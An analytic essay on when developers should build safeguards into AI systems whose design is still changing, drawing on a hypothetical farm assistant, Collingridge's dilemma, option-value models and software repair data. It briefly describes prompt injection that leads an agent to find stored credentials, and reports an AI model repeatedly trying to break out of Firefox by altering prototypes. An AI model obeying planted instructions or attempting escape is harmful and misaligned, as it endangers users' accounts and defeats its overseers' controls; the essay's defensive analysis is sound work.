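# When to build safeguards into an AI system that is still changing shape

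## What it means for an AI system to change shape, and why timing matters

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system. It can come very early, as a filter on the text a model learns from, or very late, as a rule about which files the finished product may open. While they are still redesigning the system, developers usually have to decide when to build each safeguard. If they build one at once, they may put it where the finished system does not need it. If they wait for the design to settle, the same safeguard may cost more, or they may never build it.

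A system's shape is its parts (data, model, surrounding software, tools, users and hardware) and how they connect. A chatbot that gains web search has changed shape, even if its model is the same.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Training runs in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific papers. Midtraining continues on a smaller and more selective mix. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between the first stage and the last. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations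 and rewards for good results. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training in which each stage starts from the saved weights of the one before.

A developer can add a safeguard at any of these stages, or outside the model altogether. It can filter the training data to remove papers on making viruses more contagious. During post-training, it can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, the safeguard most users have seen. It can also adjust the finished weights until the model no longer answers questions about a given poison.

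The harness surrounds the model, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent. Input and output filters, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists among developers' defenses, usually belong here. Tools and permissions determine what the model can act on. In the agent service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the model's code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off space that cannot reach the digital keys to a customer's accounts. The last part of the system is its buildings and hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, to keep foreign states from stealing models.

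Most developers use several layers of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defense in depth, where one layer makes up for a failure in another. This works best when the layers fail separately, but a redesign can displace several of them at once.

### How fast each layer moves, and what it costs to reopen

The harness is ordinary software, and a team can rewrite part of it in an afternoon. It also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, and the resets became useless. Engineers had added them mainly to improve the work, not to prevent harm, but the company makes the same point about a safeguard. When engineers narrow what a digital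 key permits, they rely on a guess about what the model will be unable to do with it.

An administrator can change an AI system's permissions in minutes. Knowing what to forbid is harder, because each new tool creates ways to cause harm that the old rules don't cover.

Reopening the training takes days or weeks. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of the time that one model with 32 billion weights took at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for about 44 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips, midtraining for a day and a half, and an extra stage for long documents for one day. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team had to try many settings to find good ones. At two dollars per chip-hour the whole comes to $2.75 million. The same figures give a rough price for reopening a single stage. The first step of post-training,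 in which the model imitates example conversations, used 1,024 chips for 36 hours, or about $74,000. Pretraining alone comes to nearly $2 million, and since every later stage builds on its result, a developer who wants to filter the data again pays for those stages too. An edit to the finished weights is itself a short piece of training and falls at the cheap end. (These sums are small beside what the leading companies spend, and a company that puts more of its computing into post-training will see a narrower gap.)

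The training data can change even during a run. Not quite halfway through pretraining, the *K2-Horizon* team moved its largest model to a new mix with more web text and less source code. From then on, a filter tuned to the first mix would have been applied to a different one. The team's outline of the whole sequence puts the safety check last, after the work to make the model run efficiently. If a check that late finds a fault that began in the pretraining data, the only easy fixes are in the outer layers.

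Buildings and hardware take by far the longest. Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states from breaking into an AI system. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) focus the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* on whatever needs planning years ahead, such as construction and hardware purchases. Their target is 2028 or 2029, and they write that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The delay need not come from waiting for new inventions, since RAND judges that proven technology is enough for the data centers it proposes.

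### One product in three shapes

Furrow is a hypothetical assistant that a small company sells to farmers. Farmers use fertilizer and pesticide, but someone could also use them to make a bomb or a poison, so the company must guard against misuse.

The first version of Furrow answers questions in short chats. The company trains the model to refuse requests for explosives and puts a filter in the harness that checks each question and each answer separately. On Fridays, employees read a sample of the week's chats. At this stage, any harm will occur within a single exchange, which is where the company is looking for it.

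A year later, Furrow has a memory, and a chat can run for a whole growing season. When the text gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the model keeps notes in files. Anthropic describes both techniques. The filter still reads one message at a time, so it doesn't stop someone who spreads a recipe over six weeks of innocent-looking questions. It also misses the notes, because they reach the model from a file and the company put the filter on messages from the user. On Friday, the employees open a few days of somebody's chat and see a farmer asking about nitrogen. Because the filter hasn't broken, nothing prompts the company to check it. It has become a misplaced safeguard, one that still runs but no longer covers the risk because the system has changed around it.

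In its third year Furrow becomes an agent and works for days without supervision. It reads suppliers' websites, runs code on harvest figures and orders supplies through the farm's account. The filter on answers now checks a closing message such as "order placed", but any harm would be in the order itself. Much of the text that reaches the model comes from strangers' web pages, where a stranger can plant instructions in an attack called prompt injection. It therefore matters where the harness keeps the password for the supplier's account. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, agents often run alongside such credentials, and Anthropic's own service began that way. Under that arrangement, a planted instruction only had to get the model to read its own surroundings to find the credentials.

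The change would affect some of the other safeguards more than others. The model learned its refusals from questions, so the company would have to test whether they hold for a purchase on the third day of a task. A filter on the training data would also be less useful, since an agent with a browser can look up what the model never learned. The locks on the data center would work as before. A limit on what the supplier accepts from Furrow's account would also still work, because the connection to the supplier can stay the same while everything behind it changes.

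### Four outcomes and three dates

Each safeguard has four possible outcomes. Furrow's company may build it early and in the right place. The company may build it early, but the safeguard ends up in the wrong place, as the message filter did. It may retrofit the safeguard, which means adding it after building or releasing the part that needs protecting, as it would if it moved the password once the agent was on sale. Or it may never build the safeguard.

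When the company decides, it cannot tell whether a safeguard is well placed, because that depends on what Furrow turns into. If it waits, it mostly controls whether it retrofits safeguards later or never adds them. A misplaced safeguard uses up the budget and leaves people wrongly believing they are protected. Waiting has what economists call option value, because the company can spend the budget it kept on the risk that actually appears. But in the meantime the product runs unprotected, and known flaws can accumulate as security debt.

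"Early" can also mean different things, because a developer may design a safeguard, install it and switch it on at three different times. Furrow's engineers could design a purchase limit in the first year, add it to the harness in the second with the setting off, and turn it on the day the agent ships. A design on paper is easy to discard if the plans change. An installed safeguard gives no protection until someone switches it on.

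A safeguard's lead time is the gap between deciding on it and having it work, and it limits how long a developer can wait. For SL5, that gap is years. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said the mission of a task force of about 40 people was to create the option for American AI labs to deploy SL5 within three years. The task force wants a lab to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to, so much of the design and construction has to happen before anyone decides to use it. If a safeguard has a lead time of three years and the risk is two years away, the developer is already late, even if the system's design is still unsettled.

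### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of the general problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Today the damage is plain, but changing the car means also changing the many things that depend on it, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

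He thought reliable forecasts about a young technology were out of reach, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling link this to keeping several options open and to a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He worried about projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and specialized infrastructure.

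Collingridge was writing about whole societies, and a company redesigning its own product has far more control than a government dealing with millions of cars. Still, his terms fit the layers of an AI system fairly well. A harness has a low control cost, while a secure data center has nearly every trait that worried him. His advice therefore both supports and counts against the SL5 effort. Its case for starting now is that this keeps an option open, which he recommended, but the project it wants to start is large, slow and expensive, which he warned against.

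Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, as Collingridge admitted, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. But in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have foreseen the pollution. And if ignorance is total, a developer has no reason to prefer the correctable design and might as well pick at random. Croy's milder conclusion is that knowledge comes in degrees, and that while it is scarce a developer should pursue varied designs and make sure some of them are easy to correct.

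How much a developer can know early depends heavily on the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma less crippling than its starkest versions suggest, especially where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Password theft is also a familiar harm, and Furrow's company could have planned for it long before it knew what the agent would look like. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and an agent that can do almost anything on a computer fits that description rather well.

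Correction also has to come in time. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises the problem of acting too late, which applies to AI systems whose weights anyone can download, such as K2-Horizon and Olmo 3. If their makers improve a safeguard next month, the copies already on other people's computers stay as they are.

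## What decision models say about acting now or waiting

For about fifty years, economists have modeled the choice between acting now and waiting, mostly using examples of forests, factories and pollution. Much of this work relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

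Suppose a town owns an open field. It can build on the field now, which is permanent, or wait until next year, when it will know what both uses are worth. If it waits, it can pick the better use, so it can expect E[max(D, P)], where D and P are the later values of the developed and preserved land, and E is the average over everything that might happen. A planner who works only from averages would calculate max(E[D], E[P]), which is never larger and often smaller. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls this gap option value and admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analyzed a similar problem, a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain values with averages will choose the irreversible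 option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied this reasoning to companies. The simplest example is in Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386, even though the company gives up the first year's sales. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the risk of a bad investment it couldn't undo.

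The reward for waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) simulated projects whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably. They found that, for reasonable inputs, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

All of this depends on two conditions, which Fisher spells out. Whoever waits must learn something in the meantime and still be able to act on it. The company behind Furrow, the hypothetical farm assistant, will learn what its agent looks like by building it. It will learn how people misuse the agent only if somebody reads the logs. If it has let customers download the model's weights, it may learn a great deal but be unable to do anything about their copies.

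### Both choices can be hard to undo

In the factory example, only the company's spending is irreversible. The damage from pollution may be permanent too, as may the harm that AI safeguards are meant to prevent. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". A power company can't recover the cost of installing scrubbers on its chimneys, which is a reason to wait, but greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

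His simplest model includes both, and in it uncertainty favors waiting. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a policy is worth adopting once the harm from one more unit of pollution equals the cost of preventing it. Uncertainty about future harm multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as the uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the harm must be twice the cost of preventing it.

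That result shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because this version of the model assumes that the policy is all-or-nothing, that its entire cost is sunk, and that harm grows in proportion to pollution, with no sudden catastrophe. Other assumptions can lead to different results. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the tension between polluting less now, in case the damage is permanent, and spending less on equipment that may turn out to be useless. According to Pindyck, an earlier model of Kolstad's favors cutting pollution sooner when people are learning fast, as long as the spending is recoverable. If part of the spending is sunk, uncertainty could favor either acting sooner or waiting.

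The value of waiting to build a safeguard therefore depends a lot on where it sits. Waiting to set permissions has little option value because they are easy to correct later, as Collingridge recommended. Filtering pretraining data is harder to reverse, more like building the factory, but releasing the weights of an unfiltered model is just as hard to undo.

### A small cost model

A simple model can compare these costs. The numbers are invented for illustration. One unit is the cost of building the safeguard once, at the start.

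| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of building the safeguard now | 1 |
| p | Chance that a redesign leaves it in the wrong place | 0.6 |
| d | Cost of removing a misplaced safeguard | 0.2 |
| H | Harm while the system runs without it | 0.1 |
| r | Retrofit multiplier, the later cost compared with C | 1.5 |
| q | Chance that the company postpones it and never builds it | 0 or 0.2 |
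| L | Loss if the company never builds it | 5 |

A company that acts early pays C to build the safeguard. If a redesign then leaves the safeguard in the wrong place, which has probability p, the company pays d to remove it and C to build it again. The expected cost is C + p(C + d). With C = 1, p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, this is 1 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.72.

A company that waits accepts the harm H in the meantime. It then either pays for the retrofit or, with probability q, never does it, so its expected cost is H + (1 − q)rC + qL. If it is certain to follow through, q is 0 and waiting costs 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.60, slightly less than acting early. If q is one in five, waiting costs 0.1 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.30.

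The two plans break even when q is about 3.4 percent. Waiting is better only if the team would carry out its postponed safety work more than 96 times in 100, even though a redesign is more likely than not in this example. At q = 0.2, acting early has the lower expected loss even if a redesign is certain (2.20 against 2.30). At q = 0, waiting is better whenever the chance of a redesign is above 50 percent. So whether anyone will come back to do the work may be a more important disagreement than whether the design will change.

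### How "later" becomes "never"

When a safeguard is missing, usually nobody decided to leave it out. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) offers a good explanation of how this happens, based on present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. In the paper's model, a person multiplies all future costs and benefits by a number β, which is below 1 for anyone with this bias.

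In their example, you have four Saturdays to write a report, and writing it means missing that week's movie. The movies get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst movie. Now suppose β is one half. Missing a movie worth 3 today feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, since half of 5 is 2.5, so you put the report off. You put it off again on the second Saturday, when you compare 5 with 4, and on the third, when you compare 8 with 6.5. You therefore write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best movie.

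This happens to people the authors call naive, because each week they expect to do the work the next week. A sophisticated person has the same bias but knows about it, and so writes the report on the second Saturday, foreseeing that it would otherwise slip to the fourth. The authors also prove that even a tiny bias can severely harm a naive person who faces an unpleasant task, because many small delays add up. A sophisticated person with a tiny bias loses very little.

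The report in the model eventually gets written because the last Saturday is a deadline. Safeguards often have no deadline. Suppose a safeguard takes ten days of work, each week without it does damage equal to one day of work, and β is 0.9. To the team, doing the work now counts as 10 days and doing it next week counts as 0.9 × (10 + 1) = 9.9 days, so it waits. The next week it faces the same comparison. After a year it has accepted damage equal to 52 days of work to avoid ten days of work. The model describes one person, but quarterly targets and managers who soon change jobs can have much the same effect in a company.

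Present bias can also make people act too soon, when the reward comes first and the cost later. A company that wants something to announce on launch day may install a visible safeguard before it knows where the safeguard belongs. Being aware of the bias can make people act even sooner. When O'Donoghue and Rabin make the movie the reward and give each person a coupon for only one of the four, the naive person sees the third movie. The sophisticated person gives in on the first Saturday because they expect to give in later anyway.

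A safeguard can go unbuilt even without procrastination. In the cost model, L is the loss to everyone, including people who never bought the product. If the company bears only a quarter of it, the company's own loss is 1.25. It would pay 1 up front for a safeguard that works, but a retrofit costs 1.5, so once it has waited, it is better off doing nothing. Its customers and their neighbors bear the rest of the loss. Bohme and Moore (2010), in *The iterated weakest link*, make a related point about computer security. They say practices that look lax may be a reasonable response to a company's own situation, and they see a role for policymakers in reducing the harm to others.

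Competition adds to the pressure to postpone safeguards. Pindyck notes that waiting loses its value when a rival may take the market first. That is a reason to release a product early, and building a safeguard delays the release. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A retrofit that halts development for three months would use up a quarter of that lead. If a team has another release every quarter, it may never get the quiet month it was waiting for to add safeguards.

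### Preparing without committing

The company can also do a little work now to make the later work easier and more likely to happen. Furrow's engineers could route every purchase through one piece of code, where they can add a spending limit later. They could assign the limit to a named person, reserve time for building it, and agree that the agent won't ship until it works.

Suppose this preparation costs 0.2, cuts the retrofit multiplier from 1.5 to 1.1 and lowers the chance of never doing the work to 2 percent. The expected cost is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.98 × 1.1 + 0.02 × 5, or about 1.48. That is lower than the cost of acting early, and lower than the cost of waiting even for a company that is certain to do the work later. If the chance of a redesign were below about 40 percent, though, building the safeguard straight away would be cheaper.

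Preparation is worthwhile only if it makes the retrofit both cheaper and almost certain to happen. If it makes the retrofit cheaper but leaves a one-in-five chance that nobody does it, the total is 2.18. If it makes the retrofit almost certain but no cheaper, the total is 1.87. In either case, the company should have built the safeguard at the start. Even well-designed code is therefore a poor investment if nobody is assigned to do the retrofit by a set date.

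*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies adopting AI. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, compares full deployment now, a small pilot, and waiting. A company that deploys now captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements in AI, because its system is built around today's models. If the company learns nothing extra from deploying, faster expected progress favors waiting over deploying whenever ρ is smaller than the chance that adoption will pay off later. For example, if that chance is 80 percent and the system would capture half of later improvements, faster expected progress favors waiting. A pilot beats waiting when what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs.

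Tewari's model covers products rather than safeguards and leaves out competition. Still, ρ corresponds naturally to the share of a redesigned system that an early safeguard would still cover. If that share is high, p is low and there is less reason to wait. The pilot corresponds to preparation, and both help only if what the team learns carries over to the full system.

### Where the model breaks down

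The cost model underestimates the cost of acting early because it assumes that when a redesign leaves a safeguard in the wrong place, the company notices and replaces it. That didn't happen with Furrow's message filter. If m is the chance that nobody notices and the company suffers the full loss L, the expected cost of acting early becomes 1.72 + 2.28m. When m is a little above 25 percent, acting early costs as much as waiting with a one-in-five chance of never doing the work. A company that forgets to check its old safeguards probably also forgets to build the ones it postponed, so the same carelessness raises the expected cost of both plans.

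The model also leaves out what a team learns by running an early safeguard. If that experience cuts the cost of the second version by a fifth, the cost of acting early falls from 1.72 to 1.60, the same as waiting with perfect follow-through. This learning matters because uncertainty about where attacks will come from is one of the better reasons to wait. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to include security work before release, and treats that work as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raise the attacker's costs. On that view, a team can resolve some of its uncertainty only by starting the work.

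Gan studies how long such knowledge has to last. In this model, an AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI systems more capable, and safety research, which reduces the danger from every later system. In the starting scenario, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. A 12-month pause for safety research at the start lowers this to 15 percent, and no later pause does better.

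Gan then tests assumptions that are more favorable to waiting. If half of the early knowledge becomes outdated as the models improve, the best time to start moves to about the second month, with almost no gain over starting at once. If later safety research is also three times as productive, the best time moves to the ninth month. Even then, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points more than an immediate pause would. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and they concern research, which can carry over to a new model more easily than a filter can. Still, they suggest that safety work can be worth doing early even if it later loses much of its value.

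Very large harms cause a different problem. If L is 500 instead of 5, the break-even value of q falls to about 1 in 4,000, and nobody can estimate a team's reliability that finely. The average then mostly reflects a guess. Gan instead reports the risk of catastrophe separately from customers' losses and tests each plan against a limit on the risk in any month. The early pause that cuts the total risk to 15 percent still breaks the monthly limit. Furrow's company could similarly accept no more than a 1 percent chance of never having the safeguard, then look for the cheapest plan that meets that limit. The preparation plan, at 2 percent, would not qualify, so the company would have to prepare more thoroughly, or build early and keep checking.

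### Which numbers a company could measure

Security researchers have tried to quantify a similar problem, which is when to install a software patch. A company that installs one too soon may get a faulty patch, and one that waits too long may get hacked. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie and colleagues (2002) plotted both risks over time and put the best moment to patch where the lines cross. They also collected data on real patches to make the model usable. For sites with a very high risk of attack and plenty of staff for testing, the best moment is immediately. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model for the software maker, which adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch, and also finds that releasing a patch earlier isn't always better.

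A developer of AI systems could get several of its own inputs in the same way. Timesheets and computing bills would give C and d. Past redesigns would show how often a safeguard ended up in the wrong place (p), and planted test cases would show how often staff failed to notice (m). Records of software projects would help estimate r and q. Incident reports give a rough figure for H, though they omit undetected harm. Past losses can supply L for common accidents, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Gan faces the same difficulty, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

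If a company has time to measure only one of these, q is a good choice. In the example, an error of ten percentage points in p changes the expected loss from acting early by 0.12, while the same error in q changes the expected loss from waiting by 0.35. q is also one of the easier numbers to estimate, because the company can list the safety work it postponed two years ago and count how much of it now exists.

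## What software records show about late and postponed fixes

AI companies haven't been building safeguards long enough to have good records of r, the cost model's retrofit multiplier, or of q, the chance that postponed work never gets done. Software companies have been logging their repairs for about fifty years, and their logs are a reasonable substitute if we keep r and q separate, because a late fix can take little work and still never get made.

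### The rising cost curve

Generations of programmers have learned that a mistake gets far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. The usual source is a chart in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) by Barry Boehm, a software engineer who first reported the effect in 1976. The chart plots the relative cost of a fix against the phases of a project: requirements (deciding what the program should do), design, coding, testing and use by customers. The cost grows about a hundredfold on large projects before customers receive the software, and less steeply on small ones.

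The chart has a sensible argument behind it. Correcting a wrong sentence in the requirements early only means rewriting it, but correcting it late may also mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and several pages of the manual. If safeguards behaved like this, r would be closer to 100 than to the 1.5 in the cost model, and waiting would be a bad choice for almost any developer.

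The evidence that delayed issues are harder to fix is much weaker than the argument for it. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations for this claim and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's book or his related papers. His data came from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, when people still programmed with punch cards. Those sources didn't publish their individual data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" means working hours or money. Later sources often add little evidence. A 2004 paper on NASA projects listed nine sets of figures as though each came from a study, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's came from real project data. Four were invented examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

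The programmer Laurent Bossavit describes a misreported source in *Diseased disciplines*. Many authors support the curve by citing a 1999 conference talk by Robert Grady, and print a chart in which a mistake in the requirements costs more to fix the later it is discovered. Grady's own chart covers only mistakes discovered after the software went on sale, and groups them by when they were made. Mistakes from the specification stage cost the most to fix and mistakes from testing cost the least. The chart is therefore evidence that early mistakes are expensive, but it doesn't compare late fixes with early ones.

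Even that evidence is shaky. In an article ten years earlier, apparently about the same study, Grady admitted that it hadn't accurately recorded how long fixes took, so he had used average times from several other studies. His talk was therefore not fully independent confirmation, since it relied partly on older numbers.

Not all of Bossavit's readers agreed that this discredits the idea. One replied that the basic reasoning doesn't depend on statistics, because a bad decision takes more work to reverse when more code depends on it. The same reader pointed out that mistakes that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any repair is slow. Mistakes found late could therefore take longer to fix on average even if waiting didn't make any particular fix slower.

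### What 171 projects logged

Menzies and colleagues then tested the curve on newer data from 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico. The projects included banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools, and the typical one had six people and lasted about two months. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers using it time their work to the minute and record the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed.

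To get the cost of a fix, the researchers took all the working time in a review or test session and divided it by the number of defects the team dealt with there. If three people spend half an hour reviewing a design and find nine defects, each defect costs ten minutes. The researchers then compared defects with the same origin, so that they weren't mixing coding slips with mistakes in the requirements. These are some of the median times, in minutes:

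| Origin of the defect | Removed at an early check | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

(Integration testing checks whether the parts work together, and system testing checks the whole product.)

None of the increases in repair time came close to a hundredfold. The researchers found only one statistically significant increase, in defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. At the 90th percentile of repair time, a requirements defect took 42 minutes at the first review and 126 minutes in system testing, also a threefold increase.

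The study is less decisive about smaller increases. In the table, a requirements defect takes about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review, but repair times vary so much that the statistical tests couldn't distinguish this increase from noise. The researchers were looking for a very large effect. They have good evidence that r isn't usually 100 for ordinary defects, but their data can't establish whether it is 1 or 2.5. That difference matters in the cost model because a company that is certain to follow through should wait only if r is below about 1.6.

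The researchers acknowledge other limits. Two of the four worked for the institute that promotes the Team Software Process. The method also pushes teams to look for defects early, and these teams removed 44 percent of their defects before coding began. The researchers didn't account for how serious each defect was, and they had too few projects of particular kinds to check those kinds separately.

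The data stop when customers receive the software, which is their most important limit when applied to safeguards. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve is already steep before that point, so a strong effect should have appeared anyway. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but it doesn't help much with a safeguard that a company adds to a product with a million users, when it also has to deal with existing customers' data, contracts and habits.

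They don't claim that late fixes are never more expensive. They suggest that the effect may persist in very large systems, or that modern tools and working methods have reduced it. The older belief remains popular. In a review of the paper, Wilson (2021) found that all four undergraduate software engineering textbooks still on hand teach the exponential curve.

### Why a missing safeguard isn't an ordinary defect

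Under the Team Software Process, a defect is anything in a product that people have to correct after making it. That includes typing errors that reviewers catch, and about a quarter of the fixes in the study were to documentation. But if nobody asked for a safeguard, a product without one is correct as specified, so the missing safeguard wouldn't appear in the log. The repairs in the log are also tiny compared with most safeguards. Furrow's company, for example, would need more than 13 minutes to add a spending limit to its agent.

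Programmers can repair most logged flaws in one place, and this is often true even of security flaws. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) sorts repairs by the number of lines added or deleted, and 73.9 percent fall into the two smallest categories. The size of the repair had no clear connection to the kind of mistake.

Repairs to the software around AI agents can be much larger. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers servers that give agents access to tools such as files or databases. In most of the flaws, untrusted text could reach a sensitive operation without a proper check. An average fix changed 203.6 lines, in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Attackers could still exploit 4 of the 41 repaired cases, so a developer who has paid for a retrofit may have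 to pay again. (These are averages, and a few very large repairs may have pulled them up.)

The part of a system that a safeguard changes may be a better guide to how much work it takes to add than the safeguard's purpose. *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022) summarizes research at the software company SAP that first identified 65 factors affecting the effort of fixing a security flaw. The researchers then tried to predict repair times from the company's records, and found that the part of the software containing the flaw was more useful for this than the type of flaw. By the same logic, a filter against bomb recipes could be easy to add to Furrow's harness but hard to add to its pretraining data.

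A safeguard can also require changes throughout the design. Suppose Furrow's company wants the agent to treat everything it reads on a stranger's website as untrusted. The harness would have to label that text when it arrives, keep the label when it summarizes the text or saves it in a note, and check the label before every purchase. Each change may be small, but the safeguard fails if engineers forget one.

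Few researchers have measured structural changes separately, but Royce did, and Menzies and colleagues report his results. On a missile defense system with about a million lines of code, changes to the design, including its architecture, took roughly twice the effort of changes in the coding and testing phases. The effort needed for those later fixes also rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the team's work to remove architectural risks early. His explanation supports early design work, but it doesn't imply that a team has to finish every safeguard early.

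Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think the old curve may still hold for what they call baseline architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier. Smaller systems on the ship, such as radar displays, can change more freely as long as their connections to the rest are well defined. In an AI company, the data center is closer to the carrier and the harness to the displays.

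Work on security design has so far focused on naming the problems. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) defines such flaws as architectural decisions that harm a system's security, and notes that one earlier catalog of them was published without an empirical evaluation. To measure r properly, researchers would need to compare projects that built the same safeguard early with projects that built it late, and none of the studies here does that. Royce's factor of two is about the closest, but it comes from one project.

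A structural change may take more work than a narrow fix because it prevents more problems. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Firefox engineers read the logs of an AI model searching the browser for weaknesses and saw it repeatedly try to break out by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. These attempts failed because the engineers had already frozen the privileged prototypes by default, which blocked the attempts without anyone needing to foresee each one.

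### Do postponed fixes get made?

On an optimistic reading, the 171 projects suggest that late work costs no more than early work. Even if that is true, a company with a one-in-five chance of never building a postponed safeguard should still build it at once, because in the cost model waiting costs 1.90 and acting early costs 1.72. So a flat cost curve is a good reason to wait only for companies that finish what they postpone.

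The largest recent body of evidence on late and postponed fixes comes from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security*. Veracode sells tools that scan programs for security flaws. It analyzed 1.6 million applications and counted security debt, which it defines as known flaws left open for more than a year.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organizations with critical security debt | 50% | 60% |
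| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Half-life of a flaw | 252 days | 243 days |

Critical debt consists of old flaws that are severe and highly exploitable. The half-life, which is the time by which developers have fixed half of the flaws, got slightly shorter, even as more organizations fell behind.

A company can fix flaws faster and still see its backlog grow. Suppose it discovers 100 flaws a month and each month fixes 10 percent of those still open. Its backlog settles at 1,000, because at that size it fixes as many flaws as it discovers. Now suppose it gets 4 percent faster, fixing 10.4 percent a month, but discovers 120 flaws a month. The backlog grows to about 1,150, even though the company fixes the average flaw sooner. Veracode attributes growing backlogs to wider testing, which finds more flaws, and to faster releases and more complicated software. The median organization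 fixes around 10 percent of its flaws a month. Veracode's top performers fix 16.2 percent, down slightly from a year earlier.

The half-life also doesn't show what happens to the flaws that nobody fixes quickly. According to Veracode, about 42 percent of flaws are still open after one year, 28 percent after two and 10 percent after five. So developers fix 58 percent of flaws in the first year but only a third of the remaining ones in the second. At the first year's rate, about 18 percent would have been open after two years, instead of 28.

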